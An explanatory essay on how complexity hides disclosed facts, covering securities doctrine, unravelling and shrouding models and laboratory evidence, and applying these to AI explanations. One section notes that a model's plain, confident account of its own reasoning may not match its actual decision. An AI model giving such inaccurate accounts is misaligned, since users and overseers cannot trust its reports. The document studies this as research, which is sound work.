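# Complexity as concealment: what disclosure law teaches about AI explanations

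## How can a fact be disclosed and still be hidden?

Disclosure law requires one party to tell another certain facts. Lenders state their charges, listed companies publish accounts, and surgeons describe the risks of an operation before the patient consents. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) dates federal duties of this kind in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. A firm can fully comply and still leave its readers ignorant, because the law often specifies what the firm must say but leaves it some freedom in how to say it. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because the companies that build or use AI systems supply the explanations of those systems that regulators and customers ask for.

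A hypothetical lender offers $10,000 for two years and charges $600 in fees. In one version of its contract, the first page reads "Total fees: $600". The other version is forty pages long and lists four separate charges: an origination charge of 1.5 percent of the principal ($150) on page 6, a servicing charge of $12 a month ($288 over the term) on page 17, a documentation fee of $45 on page 29, and a "disbursement adjustment" of 117 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, of the principal ($117) on page 38. The long contract states every charge accurately, but a borrower could sign it without learning that the fees total $600.

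The fee is a material fact, meaning a fact likely to matter to a reasonable reader's decision, and the long contract hides it in several ways. Length makes everything slower to find. Jargon ("disbursement adjustment", "basis points") keeps a reader who has found the right line from understanding it. Placement puts the line where few people are still reading. Splitting replaces a number anyone could read with parts that the borrower has to notice, put together and use to work out the total. A determined reader with a calculator can still find the fee despite these techniques. Vagueness is different because it leaves the fact out. If page 38 had read "further customary costs may apply", the sentence would still be true, but no reader could work out the $117 from it.

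American courts address both placement and splitting through the buried facts doctrine. As Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015) describes it, a company fails to disclose a fact if it buries the fact in a long document, or releases it piecemeal, so that a reasonable investor misses how the pieces connect. A federal court in Connecticut, in a 2021 ruling that Go Syfert's *Mcmahan & Co. v. Wherehouse Ent., Inc* (1990) quotes, wrote that securities disclosure is "measured not by literal truth". Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020), a law firm's note on filings with the US securities regulator, cites a 1991 Delaware decision that limits the doctrine to cases where shareholders would probably miss the overall import of the scattered facts. In another case in the note, the court accepted disclosures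 in an appendix because the main document cross-referenced it throughout. These rules protect investors, so a borrower with the forty-page contract would need some other law.

### Why lawmakers like disclosure

A disclosure regime requires a party to reveal facts to those who deal with it, but does not forbid or set the terms of the deal. For example, it lets a lender charge 40 percent interest if the lender states the rate, whereas an interest cap below 40 percent would forbid the loan. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) gives American examples including truth-in-lending statutes, informed consent in medicine and the warning about rights that police give before questioning a suspect.

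They argue that legislators keep requiring disclosure partly for ideological reasons, because it leaves prices, quality and entry to the market, and leaves the decision to the person who has to live with it. It is also convenient, since the treasury pays almost nothing, the parties are already talking to each other, and the information usually looks relevant to the choice. When a disclosure doesn't help, the remedy seems to be a fuller one, so failure rarely discredits the method. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state interest rates and fees, by 92 votes to none.

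Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure chronically fails. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call themselves strong proponents of it because the alternative, direct regulation, treats everyone alike. An energy-efficiency standard can leave buyers with appliances that work less well, whereas a calorie count on a menu helps diners who want to lose weight and lets the others order as before.

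Loewenstein and colleagues also note that lawmakers tend to require disclosure where the seller knows more than the buyer and the two want different things. The mandate stops the seller from staying silent but doesn't remove the motive for silence, so the seller has good reason to comply badly. As Ben-Shahar and Schneider put it, disclosers can "obey the letter of a mandate but not its spirit".

### The unravelling argument

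Economists have a respectable argument, called unravelling, that complexity should not hide disclosed facts, because sceptical readers force every discloser except the worst to be clear. Its standard form comes from 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose ten sellers offer goods of quality 1 to 10, each worth that many dollars to a buyer. Buyers know the range but cannot tell the sellers apart. Any seller can prove its quality for free or stay silent. If all ten stay silent, a buyer pays the average value, $5.50. Seller 10 would lose $4.50 by staying silent, so it reveals its quality. Buyers work out that the silent sellers now run from 1 to 9 and will pay them only $5, so seller 9 reveals its quality too. The price for silent sellers then falls to $4.50, and seller 8 does the same. In general, when the best silent seller has quality n, buyers pay silent sellers (n + 1)/2,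 which is less than n for every n above 1. The process stops only when seller 1 is the only silent seller left, and buyers can then infer its exact quality from its silence.

If that is right, a law compelling disclosure adds costs but no information. Theorists still find versions of the result under less favourable assumptions. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender investigates in secret and has some room to misreport, but a maximally sceptical receiver still learns everything the sender found.

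A duty to disclose rules out silence but leaves clarity voluntary, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) point out in *Complex Disclosure* that the same logic ought to apply to clarity. In their stylised version, a sender has a whole number from 1 to 10 and must report it truthfully, either as a single figure or as a string of up to 20 numbers that add up to it. If long strings leave readers unsure enough of the total, a sceptical reader takes a long string as bad news. The holder of a 10 therefore sends a single figure, the holder of a 9 does the same, and so on down to the holder of a 1, who alone has nothing to gain from being clear. Among lenders, the cheapest would print its fee on page one, the next cheapest would do the same, and borrowers would assume the worst of any lender that handed them forty pages.

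Forty-page contracts are nevertheless common, so the argument must lean on something that does not hold. Dranove and Jin list what it needs:

- Products differ along one well-defined dimension of quality.
- Each seller knows its own quality completely, and buyers do not.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The seller is a monopolist, or competes without strategic moves against particular rivals.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
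- Buyers all have the same tastes.
- Buyers draw the rational conclusion about a seller that does not disclose.
- Everyone knows how quality is distributed across the market.

They add that buyers have to pay attention to a disclosure and understand it, which they may not do if it appears on page 38.

Complexity undermines several of these assumptions. When a lender splits a fee into four parts, borrowers can no longer compare loans on a single number, because a rival may be cheaper on two parts and more expensive on the others. Length undermines the assumption that disclosure is free, since the extra pages may cost the lender almost nothing but take each reader hours. Economists use the word "shrouding" for making a price or attribute hard to notice or compute at the time of choice, and they use models of it to explain why rivals may leave a shrouded fee alone.

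The assumption most open to doubt is that buyers draw rational conclusions. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that a sceptical buyer must know what the seller could have revealed and then infer that the missing item is unfavourable. When a disclosure is complex, the buyer must know what a simple version would have looked like. Someone who has only ever seen forty-page loan contracts has no reason to find one suspicious. Laboratory tests such as Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) suggest that many readers are naive, meaning that they do not treat complexity or silence as a sign of bad news.

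The unravelling can stop even when only some buyers are naive. Suppose the ten sellers now all have a duty to disclose, but nobody can decode a complicated statement. Half the buyers are naive and value any such statement at the market average of $5.50. The other half are sceptics who correctly work out which sellers write that way. Sellers 1, 2 and 3 will then write complicated statements. Sceptics value these at $2 and naive buyers at $5.50, so average takings are $3.75, more than any of the three would get by writing plainly. Seller 4 does better by writing plainly. The three worst sellers therefore keep their individual quality hidden, and naive buyers overpay them.

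Even when no reader is naive, low-quality sellers can hide behind complexity if some of it is unavoidable. Dye showed in 1985, as *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts, that when some sellers do not know their own quality, low-quality sellers keep quiet and pass for uninformed ones. Similarly, if the ten sellers are joined by another ten, also of quality 1 to 10, whose products cannot be described briefly, a rational buyer has to allow for this second group when reading a complicated statement. Sellers 1 to 4 of the original ten then make complicated statements too, and buyers cannot tell them from the second group. The average quality behind a complicated statement settles at about 4.6, so seller 5 prefers to be plain.

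### Necessary complexity, strategic complexity and overload

Jin and colleagues grant that some disclosures are complex "by necessity", because the firm has a lot of detail to convey. Nobody can remove this necessary complexity without losing information. A loan whose rate follows a market index needs a formula, and a borrower given one number instead would learn less. Complexity is strategic when it exceeds what the content needs and the discloser chose it because it makes the content harder to use. Each condition needs its own evidence. The four scattered charges exceed what the content needs, since the lender could have conveyed the same information by writing "$600". But we can't tell from the contract whether the lender scattered them on purpose or four departments each added a clause over ten years.

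Overload occurs when added material makes a reader's decision worse, whether or not anyone intended it. A patient who hears every recorded side effect of a common drug may be less able to decide than one who hears only the three that matter. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reproduce aspirin's list, which runs from heartburn through "giant hives" to a rupture of the stomach wall, and ask which items a doctor should mention.

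Much overload starts with the rules. Each scandal creates pressure to add an item to the form, and hardly anyone campaigns to remove one. Vague mandates add to the overload, because a discloser that fears a lawsuit will feel safer disclosing everything. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe an accumulation problem, in which lawmakers consider each disclosure separately but readers receive all of them and have limited time to read them. An honest lender could therefore overload its borrowers just by obeying every rule, while a lender that tries to confuse a borrower may fail if the borrower is an accountant. Inferring motive from a reader's confusion, or harm from a devious document, requires further evidence.

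### Three kinds of AI explanation

An AI explanation here means any account of why an AI system produced an output or how it behaves. It can come from the system, its developer or its deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that scores loan applications with it. These three kinds of explanation also differ in who has to use them.

| Kind | Who writes it | Who reads it, and for what |
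|---|---|---|
| Reasons for an automated decision, such as the adverse action notice that a US lender must give when it refuses credit | The deployer | The person refused, who wants to contest the decision or do better next time |
| A model's account of its own answer | The model, at the moment of use | The user, who has to decide whether to rely on the answer |
| A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks | The developer's staff | Business customers, regulators and outside researchers, who judge whether the model is fit for a use |

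*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on all three, with the older, shorter "model card" in place of today's system card. Its loan example shows why the content matters. An applicant who learns that the refusal was based on a protected characteristic has grounds to call it discrimination, while one who learns that it was based on a poor credit history can accept it as reasonable.

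The conditions that lead lawmakers to demand disclosure from lenders also apply to AI explanations. According to Mei and colleagues, a deployer may aim to "lead a user into some action or behavior", while a user may aim to judge whether the system deserves trust. The deployer also chooses the form of the explanation. Their survey mostly describes overload as accidental, for example when users receive a model's hyper-parameters (settings that its engineers chose for training) instead of information they could act on. But they warn that a firm could deliberately provide large amounts of such technical detail to win the trust of people who cannot check it.

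A lender knows that its fee is $600, but an AI developer may write an unclear report because nobody has the clear answer. Unravelling is therefore less dependable for AI explanations than for loan contracts, because it relies on sellers who know their own quality and can prove it. Mei and colleagues note that even experts often cannot say how a neural network gets from input to output, and that the reasons a model generates may not match the decision they accompany. A model can also produce a short, plain, confident account of its own reasoning that is wrong, and being sceptical of length or jargon would not help a reader catch the error.

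## Why does competition not force firms to be clear?

A competitor of the lender with the forty-page contract could print its own total price on page one, warn borrowers about the four charges scattered through the other contract, and win its customers. Many borrowers are naive, but that would hardly matter if some firm could profit by educating them. The economist Carl Shapiro made a similar argument in 1995 about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and charge a lot for what its owners need afterwards.

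Gabaix and Laibson quote Shapiro's argument in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) and show how it can fail, even with many competitors and free advertising. In their model, when a firm educates its rivals' customers, those customers may do better by staying with the rivals.

### A bank account with a hidden fee

The model has a base good, whose price every buyer compares, and an add-on, which buyers pay for later and can avoid if they plan ahead. The base good could be a bank account, and the add-on a fee for letting the balance fall below a minimum. Three quantities decide whether banks hide the fee:

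- p is the highest fee a bank can charge before customers close their accounts, complain, or invoke a legal limit. Here it is $20.
- e is what it costs a customer to avoid the fee by planning ahead, for instance by moving money in from elsewhere. Here it is $8.
- a is the share of naive buyers, who choose a bank without thinking about the fee unless somebody points it out. Here it is 0.5.

The other half of the buyers are informed. They cannot see a hidden fee either, but they expect it to be high and take steps to avoid it. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that neither the account nor a low balance costs the bank anything, and that competition drives profits to zero.

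If a bank hides its fee, informed buyers expect the full $20 and spend $8 on avoiding it. The bank may as well charge $20 and collect it from the naive half, which brings in a × p, or $10 per customer on average. If the bank advertises the fee instead, informed buyers will pay up to $8, because above that it is cheaper to avoid it. A fee of $8 therefore reaches everyone and brings in e, or $8 per customer. Hiding pays better when

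a × p > e,

and here 10 is more than 8.

Competition leads the banks to pass the $10 on to customers by selling the base good for $10 below cost. Since the account costs nothing to provide, this means a $10 gift to anyone who opens one. A naive buyer takes the gift, later pays the $20 fee, and loses $10 overall. An informed buyer takes the gift, spends $8 to avoid the fee, and gains $2. The bank makes $10 on each naive customer and loses $10 on each informed one.

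Now a transparent bank enters, with no gift and no fee. Naive buyers who miss its advertising see one bank offering $10 and another offering nothing, and choose the $10. Naive buyers who see the advertising learn about the fee at the other banks, and can now collect $10, spend $8 and be $2 ahead. The transparent bank would leave them at zero, so it could win them only with an offer worth more than $2, and it would lose money on each of them.

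Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", where debiasing means correcting a buyer's mistake. The banks that hide the fee have no reason to educate customers either, since each naive customer who learns about it turns from a $10 profit into a $10 loss. In Gabaix and Laibson's own example, a Hilton room costs $100 to supply and sells for $80, because guests spend another $20 on extras like parking, phone calls and room service. A guest who reads a rival's warning about these extras still stays at the Hilton, because the room is priced below cost, and avoids the extras by, for example, bringing a cell phone.

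The arrangement also wastes effort. A low balance costs the bank nothing, yet informed customers each spend $8 worth of effort to prevent one. The waste averages (1 − a) × e, or $4, per customer. It accounts for the difference between naive buyers' losses and informed buyers' gains, which are $5 and $1 when averaged over all customers.

The curse arises only when buyers can easily avoid the add-on, but every borrower pays the charges in the forty-page loan contract. In *Shrouded Attributes* (Sarver 2024), a set of lecture notes on the model, competing hotels still hide an unavoidable charge, but the room price falls by the same amount, so buyers on average pay what the stay costs to provide. A transparent rival can match that total but cannot beat it. This barrier is weaker than the curse, because the rival neither gains nor loses by being clear. Gabaix and Laibson add a stronger one for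 goods that some buyers would be better off without. Someone who buys a $50 printer may not realise that running it will cost at least ten times as much, and a manufacturer that advertised the running cost would lead some of these buyers not to buy a printer at all.

### When hiding stops paying

In the bank example, hiding the fee is profitable only while naive buyers make up more than e/p, or 40 percent, of the market. If they make up 25 percent, the hidden fee funds a gift of only $5, so an informed buyer who spends $8 avoiding the fee loses $3. A rival can offer the same $5 gift and advertise a fee of $7. Informed buyers prefer this offer because they lose only $2, and the rival earns $2 on every customer. Firms then stop hiding the fee. Competition settles on an advertised fee of $8 and a gift of $8, and nobody spends effort on avoiding the fee.

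Education that stops short of the threshold can do harm. If a campaign cuts the naive share from 50 to 42 percent, the banks still hide the fee, but more customers put effort into avoiding it, so the waste rises from $4 to $4.64 per customer. The gift shrinks to $8.40, so customers who are still naive lose $11.60 each instead of $10. Sarver takes the general point from a 2014 survey by Botond Kőszegi, as well as the political point that everyone believes they gain from the subsidy because nobody thinks of themselves as naive.

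The same market can also settle in two different ways. If one bank's advertising would reach more than a fifth of the naive buyers, a market where every bank advertises an $8 fee is stable, because too few buyers remain naive to make a $20 fee worthwhile. But a market where every bank hides a $20 fee is also stable, so two markets with identical customers could end up with different fees only because they started differently.

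Learning is a more serious threat to the result. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to customers who face the fee repeatedly and learn to avoid it after paying it a number of times. Suppose the fee can fall due every month for a year. If naive customers learn after three payments, hiding the fee brings in $30 per customer over the year, while an advertised fee of $8 brings in $96. The result guarantees that hiding survives at these prices only if naive customers pay in at least ten of the twelve months, which would be slow learning for a $20 charge that appears on a bank statement.

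Gabaix and Laibson accept that customers gradually catch on to any particular fee and that its price then falls. They still expect firms to keep hiding fees, because new customers keep arriving, people forget or get distracted when the sums are small, and firms invent new fees. They consider the invention of new fees the most important reason, but it lies outside their model, which takes the add-on as given. In *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication* (2009), Carlin and Manso built a dynamic model to explore why investors' sophistication has lagged behind the growing complexity of retail financial markets.

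Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff argued in 2003 that some firms with expensive add-ons are short-sighted, and would earn more by keeping add-ons cheap and becoming known for it. That does not work in the bank example, because a reputation for low fees attracts only people who think about fees, and they do better by taking the $10 gift. Reputation could still stop banks from hiding the fee by lowering p. If angry customers and bad publicity made it impossible to charge more than $15, hiding the fee would bring in $7.50 per customer, less than the $8 from an advertised fee.

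The curse does not affect educators with no account to sell, such as the magazine *Consumer Reports*. But Gabaix and Laibson point out that non-profit educators may lack money and commercial ones may give bad advice. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managing a portfolio, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazines.

### Complexity that stops buyers from comparing sellers

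The naive buyers in the bank example overlook a fee, but *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) examines prices that are too complicated to compare. Several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses a price and how complex to make that price. When any firm makes its price more complex, more buyers across the market are confused. Confused buyers pick a firm at random, while experts find the cheapest.

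Suppose that four firms serve 1,000 buyers, of whom 400 are confused. Each firm gets 100 confused buyers whatever it charges, and the cheapest firm also gets the 600 buyers who understand the prices. If one firm makes its prices more complex and the number of confused buyers rises to 500, each expensive firm goes from 100 customers to 125, while the cheapest drops from 700 to 625. Only the cheapest firm therefore benefits from clear prices. When more firms enter, each is less likely to be the cheapest, so relying on confused buyers becomes more attractive relative to competing on price. Carlin concludes that firms tend to respond to competition by adding complexity, and that prices may even rise.

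How much this hurts buyers depends on whether one firm's complexity weakens or strengthens the effect of another's. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019) keeps the basic set-up but allows for both cases, and finds that complexity rises with the number of firms in each. If buyers get better at decoding jargon the more of it they meet, each extra complex price confuses fewer additional people, and industry profit approaches its maximum as the number of firms grows. If buyers become demoralised and each extra complex price confuses more people than the last, profit falls towards zero, even though almost every firm is using complex prices. A regulator who measured only complexity could not tell these markets apart. Chioveanu also finds that, with two firms, making buyers more sophisticated lowers prices without making the firms any clearer.

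Confused buyers may, however, consider only the offers that are easiest to compare, rather than choose at random. *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) models buyers who do this. A firm that complicates its prices risks losing them before they look at what it charges.

In *A search cost model of obfuscation*, Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) explain why a firm would waste its own visitors' time, without assuming that anyone is naive. Some buyers in their model know every price. The rest learn a price only by visiting the seller, which takes some unavoidable time plus whatever the seller adds, such as extra web pages or a long sales talk. These buyers cannot tell before they visit how slow a seller is. The crucial assumption is that each further minute of shopping is slightly more tiresome than the last.

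Suppose the highest price in the market is $50, although a monopolist would charge $70. A buyer who has found the $50 price is undecided between paying it and trying another shop. A seller could then charge $50.50 and keep its visitors a little longer. The delay tires them slightly and makes them less willing to try another shop, so they pay the extra 50 cents. Every seller charging the top price can do this, so no top price below $70 is stable. Ellison and Wolitzky call the move a double deviation, because the seller changes its price and its obfuscation together. It works even if the added tiredness is tiny.

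Technology that makes shopping faster may then help buyers little. If web pages load in half the time, sellers can add steps until the top price is back at $70. In the simplest version of the model, the whole range of prices does not change, although Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that sellers offset the faster technology so completely in real online markets. A monopolist in their model would have no reason to obfuscate, since its customers have no rival to visit.

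They reach a similar result when each extra minute is no more tiresome than the last, but buyers do not know how long a price quote normally takes. Someone who spends a whole afternoon with one building contractor will expect the next to take as long, and may sign with the first. In this version, firms nearly always obfuscate more than they need to. This lowers prices somewhat, but buyers are still worse off because of the time they lose.

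### Complexity that makes a product harder to judge

All these firms use complexity against the buyer's interest. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, show why the seller of a good product may also want a complicated description. In their model, a rational buyer studies a product and judges whether it is good or bad, but is more likely to be wrong as complexity rises.

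Suppose a buyer starts out 90 percent confident that a product is good, and will accept it if that confidence is at least 50 percent after reading the description. If the description misleads only 5 percent of the time, a buyer who judges the product bad becomes 32 percent confident and rejects it. If the description misleads 20 percent of the time, the same judgement lowers the buyer's confidence only to 69 percent, and the buyer still accepts. The seller of a good product therefore does better with the harder description, because it removes the 5 percent risk of losing the sale to a misreading.

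The result reverses when the buyer starts out only 10 percent confident. A favourable judgement then raises confidence to 68 percent if the description is clear, but only to 31 percent if it is hard. Even the seller of a bad product now prefers to be clear, because it can make a sale only if the buyer misreads the description in its favour. These figures assume that sellers of good and bad products write alike, so the buyer can't infer quality from the difficulty of the text. The familiar pattern, in which good products have simple descriptions and bad ones have complex descriptions, appears when buyers are neither very trusting nor very suspicious.

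If sellers could describe their products so clearly that no buyer misread them, they would offer only good products and describe them simply, much as the unravelling argument predicts. Asriyan and colleagues find that as long as some misreading remains, more complex products can be either better or worse. When buyers want a product more, they scrutinise it less, and sellers respond by offering worse, more complex products. When sellers' interests move closer to buyers', products become more complex and better, because buyers have good reason to trust the seller.

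In this model, competition also makes products simpler and better, the opposite of what Carlin finds for prices. Buyers who can easily find another seller are harder to please, so a seller has to offer a good product and show that it is good. Complexity does not hide rival offers in this model, so it does not protect the seller from them.

Company managers face a similar choice when they report to investors. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022), a manager who has to report news can write a simple report, a complex one full of useful detail, or a complex one full of padding. Simple reports leave out detail that investors need. Only sophisticated investors can follow the complex reports. Other investors can see that a report is complex, but can't tell whether it contains useful detail or padding.

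In one of their illustrations, half of the investors are sophisticated. The news in a simple report has a 30% chance of reaching everyone. In a detailed report it is certain to reach the sophisticated half but nobody else, and in a padded report it has a 30% chance of reaching that half. News worth $10 a share therefore moves the share price by an average of $3 after a simple report, $5 after a detailed one and $1.50 after a padded one, before investors draw any conclusion from the manager's choice of format.

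Managers with excellent news write detailed reports to get the biggest reaction from investors, while those with terrible news pad their reports to get the smallest. Managers with moderately bad news would also like a small reaction, but sophisticated investors recognise padding and would assume the firm's news was terrible, so a simple report is safer. Complexity is therefore high for the best and worst firms and lower in between. Aghamolla and Smith find the same pattern in an exploratory look at US quarterly reports.

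Investors' scepticism does not eliminate padding, much as it does not eliminate silence in Dye's model, because some managers cannot choose their report's format. Regulation may dictate the format, or the firm may have no one who can explain a complicated transaction well. The model of padding always has an outcome in which managers use simple reports only for moderately bad news, and share prices fall on average after a simple report and rise after a complex one. When simple reports convey nearly as much as detailed ones, there is also an outcome in which prices rise on average after a simple report and fall after a complex one. If so few investors are sophisticated that a simple report informs more investors than a detailed one, managers report good news simply and pad very bad news, as most people would expect.

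### What evidence could refute these models

High add-on prices alone are weak evidence of concealment, because models with fully rational buyers predict them too. Gabaix and Laibson propose testing whether buyers, at the moment of purchase, underestimate later costs much more often than they overestimate them, and whether firms make the add-on price harder to find than less important facts. On Hewlett-Packard's website, they found that the cost of printing a page took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

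The most telling test is whether customers who have just paid a fee are more or less likely than other customers to pay it again. They should be more likely to if they paid because they value the service, and less likely to if they paid because they did not know about the fee, since they have now found out. The condition for hiding also predicts that, across markets, firms will hide the fees for which a × p is large compared with e.

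| Model | What more competition does | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gabaix and Laibson | Nothing if advertising is free; makes hiding less common if advertising is costly | Firms that expose rivals' avoidable fees win over the customers they educate |
| Carlin | Makes prices more complex | Price structures become simpler when firms enter a market |
| Ellison and Wolitzky | Creates the motive to obfuscate, which a monopolist lacks | The firms with the highest markups are the quickest to reveal their prices |
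| Asriyan and colleagues | Makes products simpler and better | Products become more complex when buyers can find other sellers more easily |
| Aghamolla and Smith | Not applicable, since the model has a single firm | Where most investors are sophisticated, reports become steadily simpler as results improve |

The link between markups and obfuscation depends on what buyers can observe. Ellison and Wolitzky contrast their result with a 2010 model by Wilson, in which buyers know before they visit which firms are slow to shop at. In Wilson's model, a firm makes itself slow so that its rival will focus on buyers who dislike searching and charge them more. The firms that obfuscate therefore tend to charge lower prices than their rivals.

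Both Carlin and Asriyan and colleagues could be right about the same market, so comparing markets that have few sellers with markets that have many may not decide between them. New lenders might split their fees into more parts while offering loans whose terms are easier to understand. A researcher who gave each loan contract a single complexity score would combine the two effects and could find no change.

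## Why do readers fail to discount complicated reports?

Several of these models depend on readers not treating a complicated document as bad news. This behaviour is hard to study in real contracts and company reports, because an outsider can rarely tell how simple the document could have been. Jin and colleagues therefore used a laboratory disclosure game in which all the complexity was unnecessary.

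In the experiment, 294 people aged 25 or under each played 30 rounds with randomly chosen partners. In each round, one partner was the sender and the other the receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many figures to split it into, up to 20. A computer then picked whole numbers between -10 and 10 that added up to it. For example, a 4 could appear as "4" or as 7, -9, 3, 10, -2 and -5. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without scratch paper or a calculator.

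Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Everyone knew this and played both roles. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

Only 29 percent of reports contained a single figure, and senders with low numbers mostly wrote long reports. If unravelling had occurred, every sender with a number above 1 would have sent a single figure.

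| Secret number | Reports with 1 to 5 figures | Reports with 15 to 20 figures | Average error of all guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 72.8% | +1.18 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 72.1% | +0.94 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 61.6% | +0.40 |
| 4 | 27.5% | 48.6% | +0.23 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 39.0% | +0.17 |
| 6 | 45.5% | 25.4% | +0.03 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 19.8% | -0.11 |
| 8 | 71.0% | 14.1% | -0.28 |
| 9 | 72.9% | 12.8% | -0.37 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 9.4% | -0.40 |

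The median guess was correct for every secret number, but the errors favoured senders with something to hide. When reports were the maximum length, the secret number averaged 3.5, and receivers guessed 4.1 on average. Part of that gap comes from random guesses the computer entered for receivers who ran out of time. Without those guesses, the gap is about half a point.

Senders therefore earned more by hiding low numbers. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71 percent more than if every sender had been clear, while receivers earned about 30 percent less. About one in seven senders with a 1 gave up this gain by sending a short report. People who reported low numbers plainly also tended, as receivers, to guess one above the true number when a report was simple. Jin and colleagues suggest that they may have been rewarding honesty.

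### Naivety and overconfidence

After the last round, participants estimated the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 figures. Their average estimate was 2.5 and the true average was 3.6, so they were more suspicious of long reports than they needed to be. Only 12.6 percent gave an estimate above the true average, which is how Jin and colleagues define a naive participant. Most participants therefore knew that a long report was bad news, but guesses for these reports during the game had still averaged 4.2, which was too high.

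Jin and colleagues propose overconfidence as another reason. Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. Only about 5 percent of long reports concealed a 7. If the receiver gets half of these sums right, and the rest are equally likely to be off by any amount up to nine in either direction, there is only about an even chance that the answer is 7. If it isn't 7, it is probably much lower, so guessing 6 pays slightly more on average. A receiver who feels sure of the sum will guess 7, even after correctly concluding that long reports usually conceal low numbers.

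Jin and colleagues measured overconfidence by giving 160 of the participants four sums of twenty numbers each, with money at stake. Of these participants, 33.8 percent overestimated how many they had got right. In the main game, receivers guessed about a quarter of a point higher for each test answer they wrongly believed was correct. Guesses also rose with naivety, by about a quarter of a point for each point by which a participant overestimated the numbers behind long reports.

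Jin and colleagues also built a structural model, which reproduces a receiver's reasoning step by step, because these correlations do not show how much of the error each bias explains. The simulated receiver starts with correct beliefs about which numbers long reports add up to. It sums the figures in a report, making errors at the rate measured in the arithmetic test, then combines that sum with its beliefs to pick the best guess. It also guesses at random 7.4 percent of the time, a rate that Jin and colleagues estimated from mistakes on short reports. They then added each bias to the model separately and compared the results with people's actual guesses.

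An unbiased receiver of this kind would still guess 0.71 too high when the secret number was between 1 and 3, close to the 0.77 by which people overestimated it. Someone who misreads a 1 can only guess too high, so much of the benefit to senders with low numbers does not require psychological bias. Across all long reports, arithmetic slips and random guesses account for roughly half of the average overestimate.

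The biases matter more for high numbers. An unbiased receiver who adds up a long report and gets 9 should suspect a mistake and guess lower, so the model predicts guesses 1.66 too low when the number is between 8 and 10. People's guesses were only 0.89 too low. Making 12.6 percent of the model's receivers naive reduces the predicted error only slightly, to 1.55, but making receivers as overconfident as the test found reduces it to 0.90. Overconfidence improves the model's overall fit about eight times as much as naivety does, and adding naivety to overconfidence doesn't improve it further.

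That is good evidence that overconfidence mattered in this game, but it does not show that naivety is rare elsewhere. Participants answered the question about long reports after 30 rounds of practice in both roles, and nobody paid them for accuracy. A borrower reading their first loan contract has had no such practice.

### Why silence fails with practice and complexity does not

In their earlier experiment on silence, Jin and colleagues let senders either reveal a number or say nothing. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. But when receivers learned the actual number after every round, they became more sceptical and play moved towards unravelling.

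The same feedback helped readers much less in the complexity game. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, their average error on long reports fell only from 1.27 to 1.00. Senders got better at choosing when to hide. Those with a 10 cut their reports from an average of 5.8 figures to 2.5, while those with a 1 lengthened theirs from 14.5 to 16.0. In separate sessions, 66 people played without feedback, and their errors on long reports were almost the same size as in the main game.

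The difference probably lies in what receivers have to learn. When a sender stays silent, receivers only have to learn what the silence means, and they do so within a few rounds. With a long report, they also have to add up the numbers. By the end of the game most receivers had learned that long reports were bad news, but they still had to learn how far to trust their own addition. Jin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that overconfident people accept good news about their ability more readily than bad news, which would make the feedback less effective.

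One experiment tested whether correct beliefs about senders would be enough to prevent overestimates. Seventy participants took another arithmetic test whose answers were skewed towards low numbers as heavily as in the game, and they were told about the skew. On average, they overestimated an answer of 1 by 0.95, compared with 1.33 in the game, and an answer of 2 by 0.82, compared with 1.27. The sample was too small to tell whether either improvement was due to more than chance. A campaign teaching consumers that complexity is a bad sign might therefore do little for readers who already believe it but trust their own reading too much.

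### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Readers have to do arithmetic to follow long strings of figures, but many documents are hard because of their vocabulary. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments on the effects of jargon, with 6,698 people. Earlier research seemed contradictory, because some psychologists had found that jargon makes an explanation more satisfying, while science communication researchers had found that it puts readers off by making a text harder to understand.

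Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that studies that found a benefit tended to add jargon to poor explanations and ask how satisfying they were, whereas studies that found harm tended to replace plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and ask how comprehensible they were. The first three of the nine experiments systematically varied all of these factors, with about 730 people in each experiment.

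Participants read explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why crushed candy gives off light or how scented candles could cause bladder cancer. Circular explanations only restated what they were supposed to explain, minimal ones gave part of the mechanism, and complete ones gave every step. The circular explanation for candles was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. In one version with jargon, the change was in "base excision repair". The table shows how much jargon changed the average rating on a seven-point scale.

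| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | No clear change | +0.40 | -0.48 |
| Minimal | No clear change | -0.60 | -0.31 | -0.94 |
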